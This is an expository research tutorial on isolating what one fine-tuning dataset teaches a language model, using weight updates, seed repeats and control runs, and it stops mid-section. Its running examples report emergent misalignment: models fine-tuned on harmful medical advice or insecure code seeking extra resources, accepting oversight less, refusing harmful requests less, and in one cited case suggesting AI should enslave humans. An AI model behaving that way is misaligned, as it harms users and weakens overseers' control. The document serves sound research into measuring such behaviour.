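# Separating what fine-tuning runs share from what one dataset teaches, in weights and activations

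## What a fine-tuning update contains

Fine-tuning means training a language model further on a smaller, more specialized dataset than the one it first learned from. Companies do it to adapt a model to a job such as customer service, and researchers also do it to study how a given kind of data changes a model. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and often affects that behaviour well beyond the subject of the new data. Much of the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning would have appeared with almost any dataset, so comparing the two doesn't isolate what one dataset taught.

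In 2025 Turner and colleagues released 6,000 medical questions with subtly harmful answers, which many safety researchers have used since. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) prints one exchange in which a user asks whether a new exercise routine and some supplements will affect their eligibility to give blood. The assistant replies, curtly and wrongly, that either one makes the user ineligible and that they should avoid both for at least six months. A model trained on thousands of these exchanges learns to give harmful medical advice. Presumably it also learns to keep its answers short, to talk about medicine, and to follow the layout of the training text. An auditing prompt in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) also lists shifts in persona, jargon, factual assumptions and refusals.

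In one sense, a dataset of short, harmful medical answers teaches the model all of its features, including the brevity, the medical content, the layout and the harmfulness. But which of these are specific to the dataset depends on what it is compared with. Correct answers of the same length to the same questions would have taught everything except the harmfulness just as well, so only the harmfulness is specific in that comparison. If the comparison is instead equally harmful financial advice in the same style, the difference is the medical content.

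### Weights, activations and runs

The *base model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study. The *weight update*, which much of the literature calls a task vector, is the fine-tuned model's weights minus the base model's, matrix by matrix. The subtraction only makes sense with the right base. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared a released fine-tuned version of OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with the main published version of its base. The cosine between the two sets of weights was 0.00 (1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles), so the two models did not start from the same random initial weights. Their difference still looked like a fine-tuning update on a standard measure of how concentrated a matrix is, scoring 0.077 against 0.080 for the real update.

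Many experiments use *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and only r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The weight update is BA times a fixed scaling factor.

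Each token (a word or a piece of one) has a running vector, called the *residual stream*, which each layer takes as input and adds its output to. The *activation difference* is the difference between the fine-tuned model's vector and the base model's at the same layer and token position, when both models process the same text. Activation differences vary with the text, even though the weight update is fixed.

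A *treatment run* is a fine-tuning run on the dataset being studied. A *control run* uses a comparison dataset and the same recipe (learning rate, number of steps and so on). A *seed repeat* repeats a run with only the random seed changed.

Models trained on bad medical advice are *model organisms*, models that researchers deliberately give a known property in order to study it. Here the property is *emergent misalignment*, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. According to Nature Asia, they used 6,000 coding tasks. When they then asked questions that had nothing to do with the training tasks, about a fifth of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers. Some answers suggested that AI should enslave humans.

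For the medical case, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned the open model Qwen3.5-9B once on the 6,000 harmful answers (the treatment) and once on correct answers to the same questions in the same order (the control). Kaplan then asked the original model and both fine-tuned models whether they would take extra resources or autonomy, accept being stopped or modified, and carry out harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of aligned answers when the models reason before replying.

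| | Base model | Control run | Treatment run | Control minus base | Treatment minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines extra resources | 95.6 | 96.6 | 84.5 | +1.0 | −12.1 |
| Accepts oversight | 91.4 | 88.5 | 85.8 | −2.9 | −2.7 |
| Refuses harmful requests | 87.1 | 78.6 | 62.3 | −8.5 | −16.3 |

Refusals were 25 points lower in the treatment run than in the base model, but about a third of that fall also appears in the control run, where every answer was correct. Comparing the treatment run only with the base model would therefore overstate the effect of harmful medical advice. The split is rough, because Kaplan had 35 questions of this kind and could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 points. The result in the first row is more certain because the control run did not drop at all, the 12-point gap has a 95% interval of about 8 to 17 points, and repeating the treatment run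 with another seed gave 12.4.

### Four senses of "shared"

Researchers call part of a change "shared" when it reappears after they vary something. They vary different things, so the word has at least four meanings.

A change can be shared *across inputs* within one fine-tuned model. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) averaged the activation difference over many inputs, treating the average as the shared component and the remainder as input-specific. Over 17 tasks and 18 models, the average accounted for 83% of the energy (the mean squared length of the differences). Some of this sharing doesn't depend on training. The shift that trained LoRAs made to each input's activations had a cosine of 0.91 with the average direction, but LoRAs with random weights reached 0.84, perhaps because the activations they act on already have a lot in common.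 An intervention gave better evidence of sharing. When Gröger and colleagues replaced everything each LoRA added with constant vectors, the same for every input, the models kept 85% of their gain.

A change can also be shared across datasets. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned one base model separately on harmful medical, financial and extreme-sports advice. They ranked its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how far each pushed the model towards misaligned answers. Three heads made the top five in all three fine-tunes. Replacing the outputs of the top five heads with those from the base model cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, while doing the same to random heads in the same layers did not reduce them. The effect was weaker in the medical model, where misaligned answers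 fell from 38.9% to 22.9%, and it was measured on nine prompts.

When fine-tunes on different datasets have similar effects, the similarity alone does not reveal what the datasets have in common. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that incorrect advice in areas from law to car maintenance produced similar degrees of misalignment in GPT-4o, and attributed the similarity to the common process that generated the data. Text format also matters. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction in activation space from each of several fine-tunes. In a Qwen model, the directions from bad medical advice and from odd aesthetic preferences, both in chat format, had a cosine similarity of 0.80. When they rewrote the same medical content as code, its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.46 with the direction from the chat version.

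A fine-tuning update also contains changes that recur across seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) explains that the seed affects the order of the training batches and the starting values of the parameters. A change that recurs under a new seed is therefore unlikely to be due to chance.

Finally, a change can recur *across base models*. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), fine-tuning on reckless medical advice produced misalignment in all 12 models tested, whereas insecure code did so in 28% of the combinations of model and seed. Different models can share a change only in their behaviour, or under some translation between their internals, because their weight matrices may differ in shape, and even matrices of the same shape don't correspond entry by entry.

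An activation difference can be shared across inputs and still be highly specific to one dataset. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes activation differences averaged over the first few tokens of 10,000 unrelated texts. For a model trained on risky financial advice, tools that translate such a vector into words returned "stocks", "investments" and prose about doubling one's money that was full of the word "risk". The average is shared across inputs by construction, but subtracting it as generic background would discard a strong clue to the training data.

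The attention heads are a similar case. They recur across three harmful datasets, but when Haseeb and Tahir made the same swap in a model trained on *benign* medical advice, its preference between misaligned and aligned answers barely moved (from −0.151 to −0.147). So the heads' effect is shared among the harmful datasets but looks specific to them when compared with benign medical advice.

### An additive model

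A simple piece of bookkeeping keeps these things apart. For run i, write

$$\text{update}_i = \text{shared} + \text{specific}_i + \text{noise}_i$$

The shared term is the same for all the runs being compared, the specific term depends on the dataset of run i, and the noise term depends on the seed and averages to zero over many seeds.

One run gives one equation with three unknowns, so any split whatever fits it. Two runs on different datasets, A and B, do better, because subtracting them cancels the shared term. What is left is

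$$(\text{specific}_A - \text{specific}_B) + (\text{noise}_A - \text{noise}_B)$$

and nothing in the two runs tells the first bracket from the second. A large difference could come from the data or from the seeds.

It is easy to mistake variation between seeds for an effect of the training data. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a system whose error appeared to fall steadily, from .049 to .035, as its training set grew through four sizes. Every model in that series used seed 42. With three new seeds at each size, average error was flat, between .0397 and .0407. The original improvement between two adjacent sizes was statistically significant, but the test accounted only for chance in the choice of test items.

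Repeating a run with different seeds lets us estimate the noise. Two such runs on dataset A have the same shared and specific terms, so their difference is only noise, and its average squared length is twice that of a single noise term. Averaging k repeats divides the noise variance by k. With enough repeats on both A and B, the difference between the two averages approaches specific_A − specific_B, and we can estimate the remaining error from the variation among repeats.

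If updates have equal length and their shared, specific and noise terms are at right angles to each other, cosines give the fraction of squared length in each term. The cosine between two runs that differ only in seed is the shared and specific fractions combined, and the cosine between runs on different datasets is the shared fraction alone. Altaf fine-tuned two small models on instruction examples and on Wikipedia text, then repeated each run. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the cosine was 0.189 between the two instruction runs and 0.006 between an instruction run and a Wikipedia run, so the update is under 1% shared, about 18% specific and about 81% noise. For SmolLM2-360M, the cosines were 0.420 and 0.004, which gives roughly 42% specific and 58% noise.

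The "noise" in those figures includes variation from data sampling, because Altaf's second runs also drew a fresh sample of the data. Altaf also found that the strongest directions of unrelated fine-tunes overlap well above chance, so the tiny shared fraction does not mean that they have nothing in common. However, the updates do not agree once one accounts for signs and for how input and output directions pair up.

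Fine-tuning runs with different seeds can change the weights in different directions and still change what the model computes in similar ways. In *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026), which covers models fine-tuned to predict brain activity, LoRA updates from different seeds were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.026), but the changes they made to the predictions correlated at 0.934. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which covers image models, pairs of seeds had cosines of 0.14 to 0.24 in the weights and 0.93 to 0.97 in their effect on how well images matched text prompts.

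LoRA's random starting point explains much of this. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) split the updates from two seeds into input and output directions. The main output directions agreed at 0.99, but the main input directions agreed at only 0.07. LoRA's input matrix, A, starts out random and changes little in training, at least in the brain-prediction models. Each seed therefore projects the input onto a different random set of directions, and the output matrix, B, learns to produce the same output from them.

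Fine-tuning runs with the same seed can look alike because they started alike. Nikolich and colleagues trained on the same set of mathematics solutions, either in full or with the wrong solutions removed. With the same seed, the two updates had a cosine similarity of 0.996, while updates from the same method with two different seeds had similarities of only 0.07 to 0.36. If a treatment run and a control run start from the same random A matrix, part of their noise is identical and can be mistaken for shared content.

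So the three terms are meaningful only if we specify whether they describe weights, activations or behaviour, and the sum need not hold in all three at once. For example, when Kaplan's training data was three-quarters harmful, the gap between treatment and control on the resources questions was 1 point when the model reasoned before answering and 30 points when it did not, even though the weights were the same in both tests. In Gröger and colleagues' work, the input-shared component alone kept 85% of the gain on tasks, and removing it still left 61%, so the two proportions add up to more than 100%.

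### The question as a causal contrast

Even unlimited seed repeats can't determine the split between shared and specific terms, because adding any fixed matrix to the shared term and subtracting it from every specific term leaves all the updates unchanged. Something outside the data has to set the split. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) explicitly defines shared knowledge relative to the pool of updates at hand, and the unique part of an update as whatever is left after subtraction. For example, updates from handwritten and photographed digits share digit recognition. If an update from satellite images is added to the pool, digit recognition is no longer common to all of it, though the digit models have not changed. The measured *specific component* is what is left after the subtraction, so it also includes the noise.

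Causal inference offers a cleaner way to put the question. In the potential-outcomes framework, which *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025) applies to stages of AI training, the effect of a treatment is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with it minus the outcome without it. Only one of the two ever happens to a given model. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) uses the same framework with training on a single example as the treatment. Fine-tuning researchers have an advantage over doctors, since a base model is a file and anyone with the hardware can copy it and train it both ways. The target is then

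$$\text{effect} = \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{treatment data})] - \mathbb{E}[Y(\text{alternative data})]$$

where Y is any measured quantity, the averages run over seeds, and the base model and recipe are the same on both sides. In words: how does the model differ from what it would have become had it been trained the same way on a stated alternative dataset?

The effect of a dataset depends on the alternative it is compared with. In *A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects* (2023), the effect of a dataset X is the model's state after training on X and another dataset I together, minus its state after training on I alone, so it depends on I. In *Datamodels* (2022), the alternative is the same training set with some examples removed. Li, Zhao and colleagues make the more general point in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) that the influence of a training example is undefined until one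 specifies the behaviour to measure, the change to the data and the training process that follows. They tested this on an image classifier small enough for them to compute the influences accurately. Removing an example and giving it extra weight produced different rankings of the most influential examples, and approximation error did not explain the difference.

If a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice is compared with the original model, every change is attributed to the dataset, including the brevity and layout of the answers. Comparing it instead with a model fine-tuned on correct answers to the same questions isolates the harm. Choosing among such controls is a practical matter, but "what this dataset uniquely taught" has no definite meaning without one.

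The definition of emergent misalignment came from a control of this kind. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that Betley and colleagues also presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, and that most of the misalignment disappeared when they trained on that version instead. Since the code was the same in both versions, the original data taught something about intent relative to this control. Nadaf then fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on both versions. The base model gave no misaligned answers, the insecure-code runs gave 1.8 to 5.2%, and the educational runs gave 4.5 to 8.0%. The insecure code therefore taught this model a little misalignment relative to the base model, but none that the test could detect relative to the educational version.

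## Choosing the control data and the repeat runs

Researchers must choose the control data before subtracting, and four kinds are common. The table lists them from loosest to strictest, with the medical advice and the insecure code as examples. None of the four removes seed noise from the difference.

| Control | What it cancels | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| No training (the base model) | Whatever the model already did | Everything that fine-tuning changed |
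| Unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles | Effects of training on almost any text with this recipe | Harmfulness, topic, and any difference in length or format |
| Benign data on the same topic, such as correct medical answers | The topic too, and the questions if both datasets share them | Harmfulness, and anything else that separates the two sets of answers |
| The same tokens with a changed framing, such as insecure code for a security course | The content of the answers too | The stated purpose, and the words that state it |

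### What each control is good for

Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model needs no extra training. The comparison suits a company deciding whether to release the fine-tuned model, because the company cares more about the total change than its cause.

A control run on unrelated text shows whether nearly any fine-tuning with the same recipe would produce a change. This control works better for behaviour than for weights. Altaf's instruction and Wikipedia updates had a cosine of 0.006, so subtracting the Wikipedia update from the instruction update would cancel almost nothing and leave the whole Wikipedia update in the difference with its sign reversed. Every control adds its own specific component in this way, so a control with striking content makes a poor baseline.

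Research on emergent misalignment usually uses benign data on the same topic as the control. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets that cause emergent misalignment, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control on the same prompts with aligned answers, using the same settings and seed. The controls showed almost no rise in misbehaviour. This suggests that the test doesn't draw bad answers out of every fine-tuned model, even though many of its questions ask for something harmful.

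But a control trained on benign answers may still misbehave. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that aligned training data can cause misalignment, across three tasks and four models. It therefore also helps to compare the control with the base model. If treatment and control behave alike, neither may have changed, or both may have, as with the insecure and educational code in Nadaf's 14-billion-parameter model.

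How much of an effect a benign control cancels also depends on how the effect is measured. Nadaf trained one model on harmful data from four domains and another on benign data with the same number of tokens and spread of domains. The harmful data raised the log-probability of a fixed set of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats. (One extra nat makes a text about 2.7 times as likely.) The benign data raised it by 115.2 nats, so about 90% of the rise did not depend on the data being harmful. But when the models wrote their own answers, a judge model rated 26.9% of them misaligned after the harmful data and only 1.0% after the benign data. Both results can hold because a fixed answer can become far more probable and still be one the model would almost never write.

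The strictest control keeps the answers and changes the stated reason for them. This isolates the effect of intent, but it can also cancel an effect the researcher wanted to measure. For example, insecure code teaches a model to write vulnerable programs whether or not the prompt mentions a security course, so comparing those two versions would hide what both teach. Secure code is the right control for measuring that effect.

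### Reference states and interactions

*A State-Vector Framework for Dataset Effects* (Sahak, Zhu and Rudzicz, 2023) defines a dataset's effect relative to a reference dataset I and measures how datasets interact. It describes a model by a vector S of its scores on nine language tests. Each test measures how well a simple classifier can predict a property of a sentence, such as the tense of its main verb, from the model's internal vectors.

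For two datasets X and Y, the interaction is

$$\text{Int}(X,Y) = S(X,Y,I) - S(X,I) - S(Y,I) + S(I)$$

where S(X, I), for example, is the state after training on X and I together. This is the effect of X when Y is in the training mix, minus the effect of X when it isn't. Statisticians call such a quantity a *difference-in-differences*.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on COLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. This raised its score at detecting swapped words by 5.8 points. When the mix also contained SST2, a dataset for judging whether a text is positive or negative, adding COLA raised the score by 13.1 points. The interaction is the difference, 7.3 points. SST2 lowered the score when added without COLA, so COLA may have been restoring an ability that SST2 had damaged.

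Some effects appeared whichever reference was used. Fine-tuning on COLA improved the detection of swapped words in all ten reference states, in both RoBERTa and BERT, a similar model. Its effect on recognising a sentence's overall structure was less consistent, ranging from +8.6 to −6.0 points in RoBERTa, though the negative value was not statistically significant.

The framework is dated. It assumes that training on each dataset leads to a single best model, so it has no term for variation between seeds, and it required about 300 fine-tuning runs per model for six datasets. But interactions between datasets still matter when choosing a control. If harmful advice would normally be mixed with a large amount of ordinary chat, both the treatment run and the control run should include that chat, because the advice may have a different effect on its own.

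### Insecure code at the first training step

The educational version of the insecure code allows a very precise comparison. Nadaf used it to examine which way a dataset pushes the model at the first step of training.

The measurement starts from pairs of answers to questions unrelated to code, one misaligned and one aligned, of similar length. There are 195 pairs, grouped into 75 clusters by prompt. The *margin* of a pair is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Its gradient, ∇M, is the direction in weight space that raises the margin fastest. Nadaf then computed the direction u of the first training step on each dataset. With Adam, a standard optimiser, this step moves every trained weight by practically the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the training gradient. For pair i and dataset D, the reading is

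$$R_i(D) = \langle \nabla M_i,\ u_D \rangle$$

A positive value means the step makes the misaligned answer more likely relative to the aligned one. Dividing the value by the lengths of the two vectors gives a cosine, which can be compared across very different datasets.

| Source of the first step | Mean cosine with the margin gradient |
|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| The same code, framed as educational | 0.0179 |
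| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Benign chat | 0.0235 |
| Insecure code, with answers shuffled among the prompts | 0.0317 |
| Random direction | 0.000003 |

Nadaf found that every direction that comes from real text pushes the model towards misaligned answers, but could not establish why. The first step on insecure code favours those answers in 68 of the 75 clusters, and its cosine is nearly 7,000 times that of a random direction. Ordinary, well-behaved chat pushes the model harder, and so does insecure code whose answers no longer fit their prompts. If Nadaf had compared insecure code only with a random direction, it would have been natural to attribute the push to the insecure code.

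So the level of a reading reveals nothing about harmfulness, and neither does a comparison between chat and code, which differ in too many other ways. The contrast between insecure and educational code is informative because the code is the same on both sides. It is also a paired contrast, meaning that Nadaf subtracted the two readings within each cluster:

$$R_i(\text{insecure}) - R_i(\text{educational}) = \langle \nabla M_i,\ u_{\text{insecure}} - u_{\text{educational}} \rangle$$

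Both readings use the same margin gradient, so the prompt's difficulty, its topic and the lengths of its two answers affect both sides equally. Pairing matters a great deal because some prompts are much easier to push than others, and the two datasets' readings correlate at 0.99 across clusters. Subtracting one reading from the other reduces the scatter between clusters to about a sixth.

The remaining tilt towards misalignment is small, about 7% of the shared baseline. It is positive in 69% of clusters, and its 95% interval excludes zero. Without pairing, the variation between prompts would have hidden it.

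The proportions were similar after a full pass through the data. Averaged over three seeds, the margin rose by 39.5 nats in the insecure runs and by 35.0 in the educational runs, so nearly nine-tenths of the rise also appeared in the control. The models' written answers did not show the difference. In this one model, then, the stated purpose of the code has a real but very small effect.

### What the two runs must have in common

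A control dataset isolates the effect of the data only if the two runs match in other ways. A different learning rate, for example, can change the update's direction as well as its length, so rescaling doesn't fully correct for it. When Nikolich and colleagues raised the rate tenfold, the update became only about three times as long, and its cosine with the original was about 0.55. Their comparison of training methods also mixed several differences. One method, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, produced an update almost at right angles to those of ordinary fine-tuning (a cosine of about 0.06). But it also used a learning rate ten times smaller and about 1,800 training pairs, while the other methods used 75,000 rows, so Nikolich and colleagues could not attribute the difference in direction to the method.

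The number of steps should match too, which usually means cutting the larger dataset down. Sahak and colleagues cut all six of their datasets to 2,490 examples, the size of the smallest.

Two datasets with the same number of examples can still differ in how long those examples are. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that has recovered from emergent misalignment can relapse. They took 6,000 questions with risky financial answers, had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each, and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky set, then the safe set, then the risky set again. About 40 safe examples seemed to cure the model, and the second round of risky advice had little effect. These results made misalignment look easy to reverse and the cure look lasting.

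Then they noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they repeated the experiment with the safe answers rewritten to similar lengths, the near-instant recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. One possible reason is that longer answers give the model more tokens to learn from in each example, so the safe phase involved more training than it appeared to. This explanation remains uncertain because rewriting an answer can change more than its length, and the experiment used only one base model. Still, matching the questions and the number of examples was not enough to make the two datasets comparable.

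Text format needs the same care, since Li and colleagues found that just rewriting medical advice as code changed its misalignment direction.

LoRA's random starting point is a less visible source of similarity between runs. Researchers on several earlier projects had noticed that the A matrices of LoRAs trained on different tasks looked alike, and had taken this as a sign of shared knowledge. Ban and Ji (2025), in *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, tested the idea by training LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarisation. The final A matrices were very similar when both runs started from the same random A, but had little in common when the starting points differed, even for two runs on the same task. A had barely changed in training, so the similarity came from the seed.

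This affects subtraction directly. If A stays close to its starting value, a treatment run and a control run with the same seed differ by

$$B_T A - B_C A = (B_T - B_C)A$$

and whatever the two datasets taught alike cancels inside the bracket. With different seeds the difference is B_T A₁ − B_C A₂. The rows of A₁ and A₂ are nearly at right angles, so almost nothing cancels, even if both runs learned the same thing. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* gives a measured case. Two of its LoRA updates, from runs that differed only in seed, were further apart than either was from zero. The distance between them was 1.4 times the length of an update.

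The treatment and control runs should share a seed if one will be subtracted from the other. If the aim is to measure how similar they are, they should have different seeds, because otherwise their common starting point will count as shared content.

A single matched pair is still not enough. A shared seed gives the treatment and control runs the same start, but the size of the gap between them may change under another seed. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once, so their claim that training randomness cannot explain a difference between the two runs is too strong. Their eight models partly make up for this, since a gap that appears in most of them is unlikely to be an accident of one seed.

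### How far repeat runs agree

In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho fine-tuned three large models that score how well an image matches a text (CLIP-L, OpenCLIP-L and MetaCLIP-L) on two tasks, classifying satellite images (EuroSAT) and classifying textures (DTD). They repeated the fine-tuning with three seeds, so the three pairs of seeds for each model and task gave 18 comparisons in total. As quoted earlier, the cosines were 0.14 to 0.24 between the updates and 0.93 to 0.97 between their effects.

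Park and Cho measured the effects of fine-tuning by recording how much it changed the match between each image in a set and each of the task's class names. For a ten-class task, this gives a table of 300 images by 10 names. Under the additive model from the previous section, noise makes up roughly 76 to 86% of the update in the weights but only 3 to 7% of its effect on the matches.

The cosine of 0.93 is meaningful because such tables don't all look alike. When one model learned different tasks, its tables had an average cosine of 0.23, although Park and Cho measured that on a different set of images. They also used the tables to transfer what one model had learned to other models, which raised EuroSAT accuracy by about 35 points. The result had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points between seeds.

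These figures don't transfer to other set-ups. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) found an average absolute cosine of 0.424 between LoRAs that differed only in seed, compared with 0.026 for the brain-prediction models. In Nikolich and colleagues' experiments, the figure rose from 0.07 to 0.36 as the learning rate increased a hundredfold. Anyone comparing weight updates therefore has to measure seed agreement with their own model and training recipe.

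Fine-tuning runs that differ only in their seed can also behave differently. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. On SST2, two seeds gave the same prediction for 98% of test items. On COPA, a set of two-choice questions about cause and effect, they agreed on only 68%, with an average accuracy of 73%. Two models with that accuracy and independent errors would agree on 61%, so which questions the model got wrong depended largely on the seed. RoBERTa is old and small by current standards, and COPA has little training data, but many fine-tuning datasets in safety research are small too.

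Seed agreement determines how many repeats a study needs. If two repeats have a cosine of c, then the average of k repeats has a cosine of

$$\sqrt{\frac{c}{c + (1-c)/k}}$$

with the noise-free update. For c = 0.2, typical of Park and Cho's weights, a single run scores 0.45, four runs score 0.71 and sixteen score 0.89. For c = 0.95, typical of their functional measure, a single run already scores 0.97. Four seeds are plenty for measuring what such models do, and too few for a clean picture of their weights.

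### An eight-run design

A reasonable minimum is eight runs, using the same four seeds for each of two datasets. One dataset is the treatment, and the other is the control, which contains benign data on the same topic, with the same questions in the same order and answers of similar length.

Eight runs form 28 pairs, which have different uses:

- 12 pairs have the same dataset and different seeds. They show how large the noise is.
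- 12 pairs have different datasets and different seeds. They show how much the datasets share.
- 4 pairs have different datasets and the same seed. These are the ones to subtract. If they are more alike than the 12 pairs above, the excess comes from the common starting point.

For a behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, each seed gives one gap between treatment and control. With two seeds, the 95% interval around the average gap extends 9.0 times the standard deviation of the gaps in each direction. This falls to 2.5 times with three seeds, 1.6 with four and 0.8 with eight. Two seeds are therefore almost useless for testing a gap, and the improvement slows after four. Four gaps will all have the same sign by chance one time in eight, so checking that they do isn't enough.

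The runs need little computing time. For a dataset of 6,000 examples of 150 tokens each and a model with 14 billion parameters, one pass through the data takes about 7.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would finish one pass in about 13 minutes and eight single-pass runs in under two hours. GPUs process short texts inefficiently, so a few hours is a safer guess. Testing takes additional time. With the eight questions and 50 answers per question that Rao and colleagues used, the eight fine-tuned models and the base model would produce 3,600 answers for a judge model to rate.

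A study of behaviour with the budget for four more runs would gain most from a third dataset. This could be unrelated text, which would show how much of the shared change comes from the topic, or a reframed version of the treatment data, which would show how much of the specific change comes from the stated purpose. A study of weights should probably use the four runs for more seeds instead.

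## Subtracting one weight update from another

The simplest way to remove what a treatment run and a control run share is to subtract one weight update from the other. The idea comes from *task arithmetic*, which began as a way to edit models with little compute. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) treated a weight update as a vector τ and added a multiple of it to the base model's weights, giving W₀ + λτ. They chose λ by testing on held-out data.

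Adding several updates to one base model produces a model that can do several tasks. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP image models on eight classification tasks. When they added two updates to the base, the combined model kept 98.9% of the separate models' accuracy on average. With all eight updates, the best combination kept 91.2%.

Subtracting an update makes the model worse at the task the update was trained on. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments and subtracted the update from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity on ordinary text, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure.

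The third operation is analogy. Suppose there are labels for whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative, but only unlabelled text from Yelp. An update for judging Yelp reviews can then be approximated as

$$\tau_{\text{Yelp, labels}} \approx \tau_{\text{Amazon, labels}} + (\tau_{\text{Yelp, text}} - \tau_{\text{Amazon, text}})$$

The bracketed term is a treatment update minus a control update. Both runs learn to predict the text of reviews, but the reviews come from different sources. For T5-base, a mid-sized language model, including this term raised accuracy on Yelp from 92.3% to 93.0%, while training directly on Yelp labels gave 93.4%. For T5-large, the gain was only 0.1 points out of a possible 0.5.

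The toxicity experiment has no such bracket. Ilharco and colleagues subtracted an update containing everything the comments taught, presumably including the topics and casual tone of online arguments. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on non-toxic comments from the same collection, but only as an alternative way to reduce toxicity. Subtracting the non-toxic update from the toxic one would have isolated the toxicity better. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use this kind of contrast to extract a style from the weight differences between models trained on opposing styles, then add it to a base model at a chosen strength.

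### The base model cancels

Write W₀ for the base model's weights, W_T for the treatment run's and W_C for the control run's. Then

$$(W_T - W_0) - (W_C - W_0) = W_T - W_C$$

A "double" difference of weights is therefore the plain difference between two fine-tuned models. The term suggests a correction for the base model and then another for fine-tuning in general, but the base model's weights cancel, so the base isn't needed for the calculation and including it corrects for nothing further. The same cancellation happens with any measurement of the three models on the same prompt. A real difference-in-differences needs a second condition, such as another kind of prompt, in which the gap between treatment and control can be different.

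The two runs must still start from the same base model. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, explain that reordering the hidden units in a layer, and adjusting the weights on either side to match, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks trained from different random starts may therefore behave alike even though their weights differ greatly. Fine-tuning from the same base mostly preserves each unit's role, so subtracting one update from the other entry by entry makes sense.

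Even then, subtraction often makes the vector longer. If two updates have equal length and cosine c, the length of their difference, relative to either one, is

$$\sqrt{2(1-c)}$$

The difference is shorter than the original updates only if c is above 0.5, far higher than most cosines that researchers report between datasets.

Noise is the main reason. In the image models described earlier, two runs on the same data with different seeds typically produce weight updates with a cosine of 0.2. The data are identical, so the true difference is zero, but if the updates are equally long, the measured difference is √1.6 ≈ 1.26 times as long as either one.

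Averaging over seeds reduces the noise. If each update has an energy (squared length) of 1, the average of n seeds has an energy of 0.2 + 0.8/n, of which only the 0.2 is repeatable. Suppose half of the repeatable part is shared with the control and half is specific to the dataset, and the control run splits in the same way. Subtraction removes the shared 0.1 from each side, but the noise from both runs adds up, so the difference has a repeatable energy of 0.2 and a noise energy of 1.6/n.

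| Seeds per dataset | Energy of the average treatment update | Repeatable part | Energy of treatment minus control | Repeatable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 1.80 | 11% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.60 | 33% |
| 16 | 0.25 | 80% | 0.30 | 67% |

With one seed per dataset, nearly nine-tenths of the difference is noise. The table assumes the noise in the two runs is independent, which isn't true of LoRA runs that share a seed.

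One can also subtract only a fraction λ of the control update. The base weights W₀ then no longer cancel, since τ_T − λτ_C equals W_T − λW_C − (1 − λ)W₀. If λ is chosen to make the result as short as possible, λτ_C is the projection of τ_T onto τ_C. Damirchi and colleagues use projection to split updates into shared and unique parts.

### Subtracting the mean of all the updates

A researcher with updates from many datasets may have no obvious control among them. A common alternative is to average all n updates and treat the mean as the shared component:

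$$\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tau_i, \qquad \text{remainder}_i = \tau_i - \mu$$

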